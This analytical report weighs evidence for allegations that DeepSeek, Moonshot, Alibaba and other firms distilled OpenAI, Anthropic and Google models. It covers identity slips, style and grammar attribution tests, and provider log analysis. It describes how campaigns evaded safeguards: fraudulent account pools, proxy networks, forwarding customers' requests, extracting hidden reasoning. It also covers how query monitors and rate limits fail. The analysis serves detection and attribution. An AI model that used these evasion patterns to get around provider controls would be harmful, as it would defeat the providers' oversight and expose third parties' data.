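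OpenAI's memo also described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Mahmood took this as a sign that distillers had become more advanced, because they were now using OpenAI's models to filter data and imitate human feedback as well as to collect training data. But OpenAI had already alleged grading and filtering in April 2025. The memo may show that more companies were using these methods, or using them better, but the methods were not new. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI did describe the "obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences as new, but these are ways of gaining access to its models.

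### How the accusation hardened

Politicians and analysts often made stronger claims than OpenAI had. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said in response to the memo that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". FDD's analyst wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. But Microsoft had declined to comment, and the unnamed people who described its researchers' observations had not mentioned R1's training.

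Mahmood told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated the committee's 2025 finding. He cited two articles. Nolan's reported Sacks's description of OpenAI's evidence, and the other, in the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was investigating, so neither was independent of OpenAI. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China repeated its "highly likely" finding in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), citing its own earlier report, OpenAI's 2025 statement and the new memo. Counting these documents as separate confirmations would mean counting OpenAI several times. The committee also recommended that the Commerce Department consider DeepSeek for the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.

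The argument about how much distillation helped relies even more on inference. Mahmood pointed out that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and argued that copying would naturally produce such a steady gap, while independent research would be very unlikely to. But Chinese developers also read American papers and have fewer advanced chips, which could keep the gap roughly steady without distillation. Even CNAS rejects a similar inference from the kinds of test on which Chinese models do well. It says that distillation and a developer's ordinary choices about where to use its resources would produce the same pattern. Mahmood conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation had accelerated Chinese AI.

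### What changed in thirteen months

OpenAI's case on access and attribution became much more detailed over time. In January 2025 it suspected DeepSeek. By February 2026 it was accusing DeepSeek employees of getting past safeguards, hiding behind routers and writing collection software. These details would be hard to invent consistently. Anthropic also named DeepSeek eleven days after OpenAI's memo, and US agencies did so in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). People at DeepSeek probably did collect OpenAI's outputs, but it is unclear how many. The committee's 2026 report quoted totals from Anthropic and Google but none from OpenAI.

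OpenAI's accusations about training use changed much less. Its claims about R1's phrasing and about grading date from April 2025, and the memo mainly added a clearer picture of intent. DeepSeek had issued a denial after those claims and before the memo, but OpenAI did not answer the denial's central point, which was about where R1's reasoning examples came from.

OpenAI is unusually well placed to test that point. DeepSeek has released the weights of both R1 and V3-Base, so the only thing missing is a set of OpenAI's hidden reasoning traces from the period. With those, an examiner could use the method of Rawat and colleagues to measure whether R1 predicts the traces better than V3-Base does. The comparison would also help test DeepSeek's defence about web pages. V3-Base had already learned from any ChatGPT answers in its pretraining data, so subtracting its score from R1's should remove much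 of their effect and leave what R1 learned later. A high score would not be conclusive, because the method can produce false positives, and a low score would not rule out grading.

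## Models that name a rival as themselves, and other resemblances in text

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that the model's answers sometimes identified it as ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* quoted one such answer, "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", and the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who had found the same claim in five of the eight answers he generated. Anyone can gather this kind of evidence by asking a model what it is.

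An identity slip does not prove distillation. A language model has no record of how its developer trained it, so when a user asks what it is, it produces the name that its training has made most probable. Distillation is only one possible reason for that name to be "ChatGPT".

### Slips by models from other developers

Google's Gemini-Pro made a similar mistake in 2023. When users asked in Chinese what it was, it identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu, and named Baidu's founder as its own. According to 21CTO's *Why Did Google's Gemini-Pro Claim to Be Baidu's Model in Chinese Chats?*, this happened even on Vertex AI, Google's own service for developers, so a reseller could not have swapped the model. Google had no obvious reason to distil Baidu's model.

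Claude has also identified itself as DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company that Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude. ZenMux, a company that sells access to many developers' models, asked 48 of them in ten languages who they were and published the 50,700 answers in its *Data Explorer*. Claude Opus 4.8 named DeepSeek in 2.6% of its answers, and it identified itself correctly in only 67% of its answers in simplified Chinese. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another.

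Models commonly misidentify themselves as other models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this in seven of 27 models. In the LessWrong survey, over a third of 102 models did so at least once.

Cases of models naming a rival as themselves also match poorly with what developers have admitted or been accused of. Anthropic accused Moonshot of distillation, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro never gave a wrong name in ZenMux's test. Musk admitted that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, but xAI's Grok 4.3 always identified itself correctly, and Grok 4.7 named OpenAI in only about one answer in a thousand. The admission may not have covered these models, however. DeepSeek's own models differ widely, with V4 Flash naming OpenAI in 2% of its answers and V4.1 Flash in 77%.

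A developer can stop a model from misidentifying itself by training it on its correct name. iFlytek, a Chinese company whose Spark model had named OpenAI as its developer, had fixed the problem by the time Li and colleagues ran their tests. A careful distiller would presumably do the same, so a model that always identifies itself correctly may still be distilled.

### Why a model gives the wrong name

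Web text in the training data is the most obvious innocent cause, and DeepSeek's account of V3-Base's training data is consistent with this. The LessWrong post says nearly all early chatbots called themselves ChatGPT because their training text contained hardly any other example of an AI assistant. iFlytek gave a similar explanation for Spark, saying it had used common public datasets that included links to OpenAI.

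The language of the question also affects which name a model gives. In ZenMux's test, Tencent's Hy3-preview identified itself correctly in 98% of its answers in simplified Chinese and under 1% of those in French. Tencent had probably taught the model its name mostly in Chinese. In other languages the model relied on whatever else it had learned, and it named Anthropic more than any other rival. It could have learned to do so from web text or from text that somebody collected from Claude.

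The answer can also depend on the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever runs the model places before the user's first message, usually without showing it. The system prompt can give the model its correct name or a false one. The LessWrong survey excluded another 25 models because every available host added hidden instructions. Without a system prompt, a model has to rely on its training. APIYI, another seller of access to models, gives this as one reason Claude sometimes calls itself Qwen or DeepSeek.

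APIYI has an interest in the matter because it is a reseller. If a customer pays for Claude and the reseller quietly serves Alibaba's Qwen, the answer "I am Qwen" is true. APIYI assures customers that a wrong name doesn't mean the model is fake, and cites a study of 27 models that appears to be Li and colleagues'. But Li and colleagues investigated whether developers had copied each other's models, not whether resellers supplied the models they sold. A developer might also forward customers' requests to a rival's model, as Anthropic says some have done with Claude.

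An examiner can download an open-weight model and run it without a system prompt, which rules out that prompt, a reseller or a forwarding service as the cause. If V3 still identifies itself as ChatGPT, the name must come from its training, but the source could be web pages, a public dataset or replies that DeepSeek's staff collected through OpenAI's API.

Li and colleagues went further and concluded that the slips in their sample were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, after finding that models with slips wrote quite differently from the models they named. This difference is good evidence that nobody had relabelled ChatGPT and sold it as a new product. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers could still write differently from ChatGPT overall.

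### How much a slip should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a slip with what an investigator already believed. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer distilled ChatGPT to make a certain model. Suppose also that 80% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and that 40% of other models do so because of web text. The model slips. The probability of distillation is now

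(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%.

Out of 100 such models, 24 distilled ones and 28 others would slip. The slip is evidence of distillation, but it is still slightly more likely that the developer did not distil ChatGPT.

The result depends heavily on how often undistilled models slip. If only 5% of them did, the same slip would raise the probability of distillation to 87%. Nobody knows the true rate, because nobody has a list of recent models whose developers certainly did not distil a rival. The rate probably also varies with the name. The web contains a lot of text by and about ChatGPT, so a model that called itself something obscure would be more suspicious.

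Asking a model the same question again adds little evidence of distillation. Beyer's eight answers all came from V3, which has one training history, so the five that named ChatGPT are not five independent reasons to think that DeepSeek distilled it. The eight answers do give a rough idea of how often V3 misidentified itself.

### Resemblance in style

Examiners can also study the style of a model's output instead of its statements about its identity. In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that 74.2% of the R1 texts it tested matched the style of OpenAI's models. The company had trained three classifiers to sort text by four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's), and counted a match only when all three agreed.

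The 74.2% figure is a share of texts. It is not the probability that distillation occurred, or the share of R1's training data that came from OpenAI. The four families did not include DeepSeek, so the classifiers could match a text to one of those families or disagree, but they could not identify a style as DeepSeek's own.

Classifiers of this kind are extremely accurate on text that resembles their training data. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced one built by fine-tuning a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retested this method on five model families, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. It picked the right family for 99.6% of texts when the subjects and model versions were familiar. Accuracy fell to 72% on newer versions of the same models,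 and to 65% when the subjects and prompts changed as well.

An examiner can use such a classifier on a closed model because it requires only text. But the method depends on a model family's style staying the same, and providers release new versions every few months. An examiner who trained the classifier on the wrong version of the suspected teacher could easily miss a match or find a false one.

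Ko and colleagues built a more robust alternative called ATLAS. For each model family, they trained a small add-on to the language model Qwen2.5-7B that made it better at predicting that family's text. To identify which family a new text came from, ATLAS compares how well each add-on predicts it, token by token, and limits the influence of any single token. It scored 74%, compared with 65% for the older classifier.

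They then used a version of ATLAS with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidate teachers on six public students with known teachers. It matched between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the right teacher. Next they applied it to recent commercial models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. Kimi K2.6 most resembled Claude in 85% of its texts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro most resembled GPT in 91%. Grok 4.7 and four open-weight models from Korean developers also mostly resembled GPT.

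Ko and colleagues present these results as exploratory and do not assume that any of the commercial models was distilled. ATLAS can reject all three candidates when none of the add-ons improves on plain Qwen. It did so for 68% and 75% of the texts by two models with no reported distillation from these families, but for at most 0.4% of the texts by the main group of recent commercial models. The two comparison models were older and smaller, so the gap may partly reflect general changes in how chatbots write. Treating the gap as evidence of distillation assumes that a modern model whose developer had never distilled GPT, Claude or Gemini would write unlike all three, and this is the assumption most likely to fail.

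The stylistic results also conflict with the identity slips. In ZenMux's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly named Anthropic in 7.3% of its answers and OpenAI in 0.5%, although its style was closer to GPT's. Kimi K2.6 wrote like Claude but never named another company. In each case, one kind of evidence might be misleading, or the two might reflect different parts of the training data.

### Tracing a teacher through grammar

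Another group of tests checks for grammatical patterns that a student picks up from its teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) replaced each word with its part of speech, which removes most of the subject matter but keeps the sentence structure. "The small model answers", for example, becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. It then trained a classifier to recognise, in the student's text, the sequences that each candidate teacher tends to use.

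*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the grammatical sequences but drops the classifier. Its method, SCOUT, gives the suspect and every candidate teacher the same prompts. It builds an average profile of each candidate from sequences of three to five parts of speech, discarding the 15% of sequences that distinguish the candidates least. It then measures the distance δᵢ(S, T) between the suspect S's answer to prompt i and the profile of candidate T.

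Raw distances can mislead, because a candidate with a very ordinary style is close to everybody. SCOUT therefore works out how far the other candidates' answers to the same prompt usually lie from T's profile, μᵢ(T), and how widely such distances vary, σ(T). The suspect's score is

Z(S, T) = average over prompts of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T).

A low score means the suspect is closer to T than the other candidates are. SCOUT names a teacher only if the lowest score is below the next lowest by a set margin.

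Developers usually go on training a model after distillation, and the harder part of the study tested whether the teacher could still be identified. Jang and colleagues collected twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, both with mathematics problems and with ordinary conversation as prompts. The method from *Who Taught You That?* got nine right on mathematics and only one on conversation. In a separate test on 38 freshly distilled students, SCOUT identified the right teacher for 33, and it produced no false positives when the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates.

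SCOUT needs only text, so an outside examiner could run it on a closed model by paying for ordinary access. This makes it the most practical of these tests for someone who trusts neither party. But when Jang and colleagues added close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates, SCOUT became much worse at picking the exact one. Frontier models have many such relatives, both successive versions from one company and rivals that may have learned from each other. The researchers also found that further fine-tuning can erase the traces of an earlier teacher, and warned that failing to detect distillation does not show that it never happened.

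### Comparing the suspect with its own past

The method of Rawat and colleagues measures how well the suspect predicts a teacher's text and subtracts how well an earlier version of the suspect predicts it, so it also needs both versions' probabilities. Jang and colleagues showed that the results depend heavily on choosing the right earlier version. On mathematics, the method correctly identified all twelve descendants of R1 when it used the model from before the distillation. It identified only three when it used a version from after the distillation, because the subtraction removed the effect of distillation that the method was meant to detect. Even with the correct earlier version, it identified none of the twelve on one set of conversation prompts and four on the other.

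The distiller's prompts can also make this method less accurate. When Rawat and colleagues had a teacher answer in a highly customised format, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. It recovered to 75% after they showed the candidate teachers examples of the student's style. A detection threshold they tuned on their laboratory students was right in 86% of laboratory cases but only 54% of real-world cases.

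The researchers nevertheless tried the method on models with disputed histories. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 well ahead of other candidates as a possible teacher of QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top as possible teachers of R1. A second test, based on o1's tendency to use unusual characters such as typographic bullets, also gave a strong result for R1. The researchers wrote o1's answers in two forms, one with the original characters and one with codes in their place, and measured how much more R1's predictions favoured the originals than the earlier model's did. The gap was 0.94, compared with between 0.06 and 0.07 for four students that the researchers had distilled from o1 themselves.

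This is the most direct public evidence from the models themselves for OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, but there are good reasons for caution. The researchers subtracted an earlier version, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older than R1's own base, V3-Base. The result therefore includes everything that changed between the two, including newer web pages containing more of OpenAI's text. The gap is also about thirteen times as large as in any student known to have learned from o1, which suggests that something besides ordinary distillation contributed. Rawat and colleagues treat the result as preliminary, and OpenAI helped fund their research.

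The assumption most likely to fail for a frontier model is that it had one teacher, whose replies were used in the last stage of training. A large developer may use several teachers, have one model rewrite another's answers, and then run months of reinforcement learning.

A provider could also reverse the comparison and measure how well its own model predicts the suspect's text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) proposes such a test for models that handle images as well as text. This suits a provider, which has access to its own model's probabilities and needs only the suspect's output. A simpler reversed test by Rawat and colleagues worked for one teacher and failed for two others, but Huang and colleagues add unrelated reference models to correct for text that any model could easily predict.

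### Comparing the suspect with models trained for the purpose

The tests described so far produce a score or a ranking. An accuser who wants to convince a court or a regulator also needs to know how often a test would flag an innocent developer. Chen and Du designed their October 2026 study to answer this question. The teacher model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the suspect models were versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

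For comparison, Chen and Du trained fifty copies of the suspects' base model on the teacher's reasoning traces and fifty on reference answers. They gave each copy a random half of 500 questions, then measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning on each question.

For question i, let g be the suspect's score. The test compares how probable g would be among the distilled comparison models with how probable it would be among the independent ones:

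λᵢ = log [p(g | distilled) / p(g | independent)].

One question says very little. A test based on a single question would rank a distilled model above an independent one only about 67% of the time, when chance is 50%. Adding up λᵢ over all 500 questions separated the two groups completely. With M independent comparison models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of independent models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1).

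If none of the fifty comparison models scores as high, p is 1/51, or just under 0.02. This is the lowest value possible with fifty models, which is why the study reported its true positive rate of 1.0 at a significance level of 0.02. To reach a significance level of 0.001, an accuser would need at least 999 independent comparison models.

Suspect models trained on paraphrased reasoning scored lower, but the test still detected them at the 5% significance level. One version of the test needs only the token the suspect would choose next at each point in the teacher's text, not the probabilities it assigns.

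The method requires access that would be hard to get in a real dispute. The examiner needs the teacher's reasoning traces, a list of questions the suspect trained on, the suspect's base model and a good idea of the training procedure. Chen and Du suggest taking the questions from the provider's logs. Fine-tuning a hundred copies of a frontier model would also be very expensive.

Even then, the p-value is valid only for innocent models that resemble the fifty independent ones. Those fifty learned from the same questions by the same procedure, without the teacher's reasoning. A real developer might have trained on a public dataset of some other model's reasoning, or on web pages full of the teacher's answers. Its model could score higher than all fifty even if the developer had never sent the teacher a request. The assumption I would trust least in a test of a real frontier model is that it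 would resemble those fifty if it were innocent.

### Deliberate distillation or incidental exposure

These tests measure how closely a suspect model's text or predictions match a teacher's, so they don't directly show whether a developer set out to distil a rival. The match can look the same whether the developer bought the teacher's replies, downloaded them in a public dataset or picked them up from web pages. Public datasets make intent especially hard to establish. According to Jang and colleagues, the developers of the open model OLMo 2 fine-tuned it on replies from GPT-4o. Anyone who reused those replies could train on OpenAI's outputs without opening an OpenAI account.

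The amount of copied text might help distinguish an industrial-scale campaign from a few stray web pages, but the tests measure it poorly. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the correct teacher ranked first after a small student model had trained on only 32 of the teacher's replies. Subtracting an earlier version's score cannot remove the effect of web pages or datasets that the developer added later.

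A provider could get stronger evidence from exchanges that only the suspected accounts received. It could take 500 of those replies, generate another 500 to similar questions that nobody had sent, and check whether the suspected model predicts the first set better. A clear difference would be hard to explain by web text unless somebody had published the exchanges. Providers can also plant signals in their replies, which makes it easier to test whether a model was trained on them. In either case, only the provider holds the material, so an independent examiner would have to get it from the accuser.

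## What Anthropic and Google found in their usage logs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of distilling Claude. It accused four more in a letter to two US senators in June and a long report in September. Anthropic relied heavily on its own usage logs, as Google did when it reported a campaign against Gemini in February.

### How a provider links accounts

A provider's records include accounts, payments, network addresses and request metadata, which is the technical information that a customer's software attaches to each request, such as its version number. Investigators look for details that strangers would rarely share. Suppose accounts A and B paid with the same card, B and C used the same rented server, and C and D sent the same 300-word prompt except for its final question. These links connect all four accounts, though no single detail appears in all of them. Each link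 could have an innocent explanation, since families share cards, thousands of students share a university's network address, and programmers copy prompts from public guides. The evidence that accounts are connected is much stronger when they share several rare details.

Timing can link accounts even when their prompts look ordinary. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request, the number of busy accounts will stay close to eight. With 40 independent users, it would vary much more. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used such patterns to find more of a campaign's accounts, starting from a few that a provider already suspected. The method worked well on several kinds of campaign, but it shows only that accounts share software, and an honest company that spreads its work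 over several accounts produces the same pattern.

A provider can also examine the prompts of many customers together. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) convert each request in a batch into numbers that represent its meaning, then measure how much the whole batch differs from past honest traffic. They set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with each other.

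But honest traffic changes over time, which makes a threshold unreliable. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried a test of this type on real chat records. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks but gave them in about 12%. Khilar's own test kept false alarms below 1% on the same records, but it could not distinguish distillation from benchmarking. Small groups of accounts only working through a standard set of mathematics questions set it off about as often as distillers did.

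According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic uses leads from intelligence partners and public sources as well as automatic tests. Its investigators then review the activity and try to work out who is responsible.

### Three companies in February 2026

In February Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The number of accounts is small compared with the 1.45 million that Anthropic banned for all causes in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

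Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It had compared network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The partners' evidence could be the best independent check on the accusation, but Anthropic did not name them or say which of the three companies the evidence concerned.

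DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but Anthropic explained in some detail how it linked the campaign to the company. The accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, which suggested that one operator was dividing work among them. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to steer away from those subjects. Any Chinese developer would have a use for such data, so these prompts are better evidence of a Chinese developer than of DeepSeek specifically.

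Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognise as a single operation because Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types and reached Claude by several routes. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A customer can falsify such metadata, so a third party could in principle have framed Moonshot, but nobody has offered evidence of this.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to MiniMax using metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap. A match in timing alone would be weak evidence, because the industry releases new models every few weeks. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests central control of the accounts, but many honest customers also switch quickly to new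 models, and Anthropic gave no figure for comparison.

Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Google's Gemini case

Eleven days before Anthropic's post, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. The range of questions suggested to Google Threat Intelligence Group that the senders were trying to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English across many kinds of task. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

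Google's accusation was much narrower than Anthropic's. Google gave no dates or number of accounts and did not name a culprit, and it said that the extraction attempts it sees come from researchers and private companies worldwide. It alleged access and inferred a motive, but did not claim that anyone had trained a model. If Google did protect the traces, whoever sent the prompts may have collected only ordinary answers.

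### Alibaba and the September report

In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab Qwen of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. They used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress and that distillation is common throughout the industry. Both claims could be true even if Alibaba did everything Anthropic described. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September.

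The September report gave much larger totals. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, accounted for over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July, and the phone maker Xiaomi for over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April.

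These totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average of 250,000, although Moonshot's total was nearly twice as large. DeepSeek also sent more exchanges in an average day in July than in the whole campaign Anthropic had reported in February. Sokhansanj had cited the small February figure as a reason to doubt how much DeepSeek depended on Claude, and the new figure weakens that argument considerably.

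The two counts for Alibaba overlap, but the later one includes at least 122 million exchanges that are missing from the 28.8 million in the June letter. Alibaba may have sent them after 5 June, at an average of about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks. That is plausible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but the campaign would then have grown after Anthropic discovered it. Otherwise, when Anthropic wrote to the senators, it must have missed many of Alibaba's earlier exchanges or not yet connected them to the company.

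Bans may have had only a brief effect. Anthropic says it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy networks. Investigators therefore have to attribute individual requests or groups of requests to a company, rather than whole accounts. Anthropic did not explain how it divided the traffic among the companies.

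### Customers' requests forwarded to Claude

In the September report, Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. A customer would send a question to Moonshot's Kimi model, and Moonshot would forward it to Claude and return Claude's answer as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

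According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was more selective, looking for customers who were using DeepSeek's models through other companies' programming tools, including Claude Code, and sending some of their requests to Claude. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to generate training data. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi had shown Claude's replies to its users.

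Forwarded requests are especially hard to recognise by their content because real people wrote them for real purposes, so they lack the repetition typical of scripted requests. Khilar concludes that it may be impossible to distinguish a campaign that uses them from ordinary use by reading the requests alone. The provider has to rely on accounts, payments, network addresses and timing.

The requests also exposed people who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A request that DeepSeek forwarded contained working passwords for a Russian government database. These details make the forwarding accusation more believable, because a company preparing training questions would have little reason to invent them. But they are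 just as consistent with replaying old conversations, as Xiaomi did. Anthropic also did not explain how it knew that Moonshot's customers had received Claude's replies.

Unlike most log evidence, this could be checked with help from someone outside the dispute. A Moonshot customer has a copy of what it sent to Kimi, when, and what came back. If Anthropic's records contained the same request a second later, and the same reply, the customer could confirm the forwarding without relying on either company's word. Anthropic did not report any such comparison, and said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about it.

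### Exchanges per account per day

A simple defence against distillation is to limit how many requests one account can send. Some of Anthropic's figures include both accounts and dates, which makes it possible to estimate whether a limit would have worked. Dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts and then by the number of days gives the average daily exchanges per account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
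|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 857 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 282 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

If each company had spread its traffic evenly across its accounts, a limit of 500 exchanges a day per account would have restricted only Alibaba, and only around its peak. To restrict Xiaomi, Anthropic would have had to set the limit below 13, a number a programmer can easily exceed in a morning. Moonshot forwarded about 30,000 requests a day, so even with a limit of five it would have needed 6,000 accounts, only 12% more than it had.

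Linking the accounts works better because it reveals their combined usage. Each of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts looks like a light user on its own, but together they are a single customer sending 30,000 requests a day. The suspicious part is that one customer was pretending to be thousands of unrelated ones, since a large software company might send that many requests openly.

Khilar's experiments support this. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns, while a test on groups of accounts caught most of the simple ones. The group test usually identified only a minority of the accounts involved. A search for accounts that behaved like some known members of a campaign found nearly all the rest, although Khilar had given it the number of accounts to find. The campaigns also made up a far larger share of the traffic than they would at a real provider, which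 makes detection easier.

The averages in the table are rough, partly because some accounts may not have been active every day. Zhipu rotated through its 273 accounts. If only 30 were active on a typical day, each would have sent about 2,600 exchanges a day, and a volume limit would have caught them easily. Zhipu's average also depends on which total is used. The 770,609 exchanges passed through one of its data-processing systems, but Anthropic attributed over 3 million to the company in the same ten days. If the same accounts sent all of them, the average rises to about 1,100 a day.

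Shared accounts make the figures even harder to interpret. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which students, professors, hobbyists and software developers buy access to Claude through intermediaries, who may divide one subscription among several customers. An account that carried six of Moonshot's requests in a day might also have carried 200 from other people. If the account then exceeded a volume limit, the provider could stop it but would learn nothing about Moonshot.

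### Evidence of training in the logs

Anthropic made stronger claims about training in September than in February. It said that Alibaba had used Claude's replies to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" about which companies were behind the campaigns, but gave no level of confidence for the claim about Qwen.

Logs can contain evidence of training when a distiller also uses the teacher model as a programming assistant. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and also had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor its training runs. An engineer who asks Claude why a training run failed may show it the code, the model's name and the data folder. These details are far better evidence of training than a large number of saved answers, though the developer might still discard the model.

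Alibaba used Claude in similar ways, to build internal systems for developing models and to research their design, so Anthropic may well have seen direct evidence about Qwen. But Anthropic published none of the code or conversations, and readers can't tell whether it saw Claude's replies going into a named model or inferred this from the timing and format of the requests.

Anthropic also reported evidence that Zhipu had distilled a rival American company's leading model to improve its own models' computer security skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude mainly to grade the rival model's answers. A company that distils models from several providers may leave part of the evidence with each one.

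All these campaigns took place alongside attempts, some of them successful, to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Anthropic has tested how much that reasoning helps a student model. According to 许's Chinese-language report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. This is decent evidence that full traces are more useful for training than summaries, but it comes from Anthropic's own experiment and can't show how much Qwen or any other rival model improved.

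### How quickly the providers noticed

Anthropic has not said how long each campaign ran before its staff noticed it. It detected MiniMax's while the campaign was still active and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but by then the campaign had already generated over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic's June letter to the senators about Alibaba covers a period that began seven weeks before the letter. Anthropic may have noticed that campaign long before it wrote the letter. It says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, and such an investigation takes time.

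By October Anthropic was reporting much faster action. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, as 许 reported. At Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day across 3,500 accounts, each account would send about 71 exchanges in two hours. If every account were banned after two hours, Alibaba would have had to replace all 3,500 twelve times a day to keep up that rate, using 42,000 accounts a day. Bans that fast would make this kind of campaign very expensive.

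They would be less effective against accounts like those that carried Moonshot's forwarded requests. An account that sends six requests a day averages one every four hours, so after two hours it may have sent none. Anthropic could ban such an account that quickly only if its first request was plainly an extraction attempt or the account was already linked to known accounts. The two-hour figure also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught.

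### Wrongly flagged customers and missed campaigns

In October Anthropic also said that its extraction classifier, which recognises attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, had a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许. The share of flagged accounts that are innocent also depends on how many customers are honest. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and 5,000 belonging to distillers, and its classifier catches every distiller but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. Of the 6,000 accounts it flags, 1,000, or one in six, are innocent. If the rate applied to individual requests instead, honest customers who sent more requests would be more likely to be flagged at some point.

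An outsider would also need to know how Anthropic decided which flagged customers were innocent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 of those bans, about 11%. These figures help only a little in estimating how often Anthropic mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, because they cover bans for every reason.

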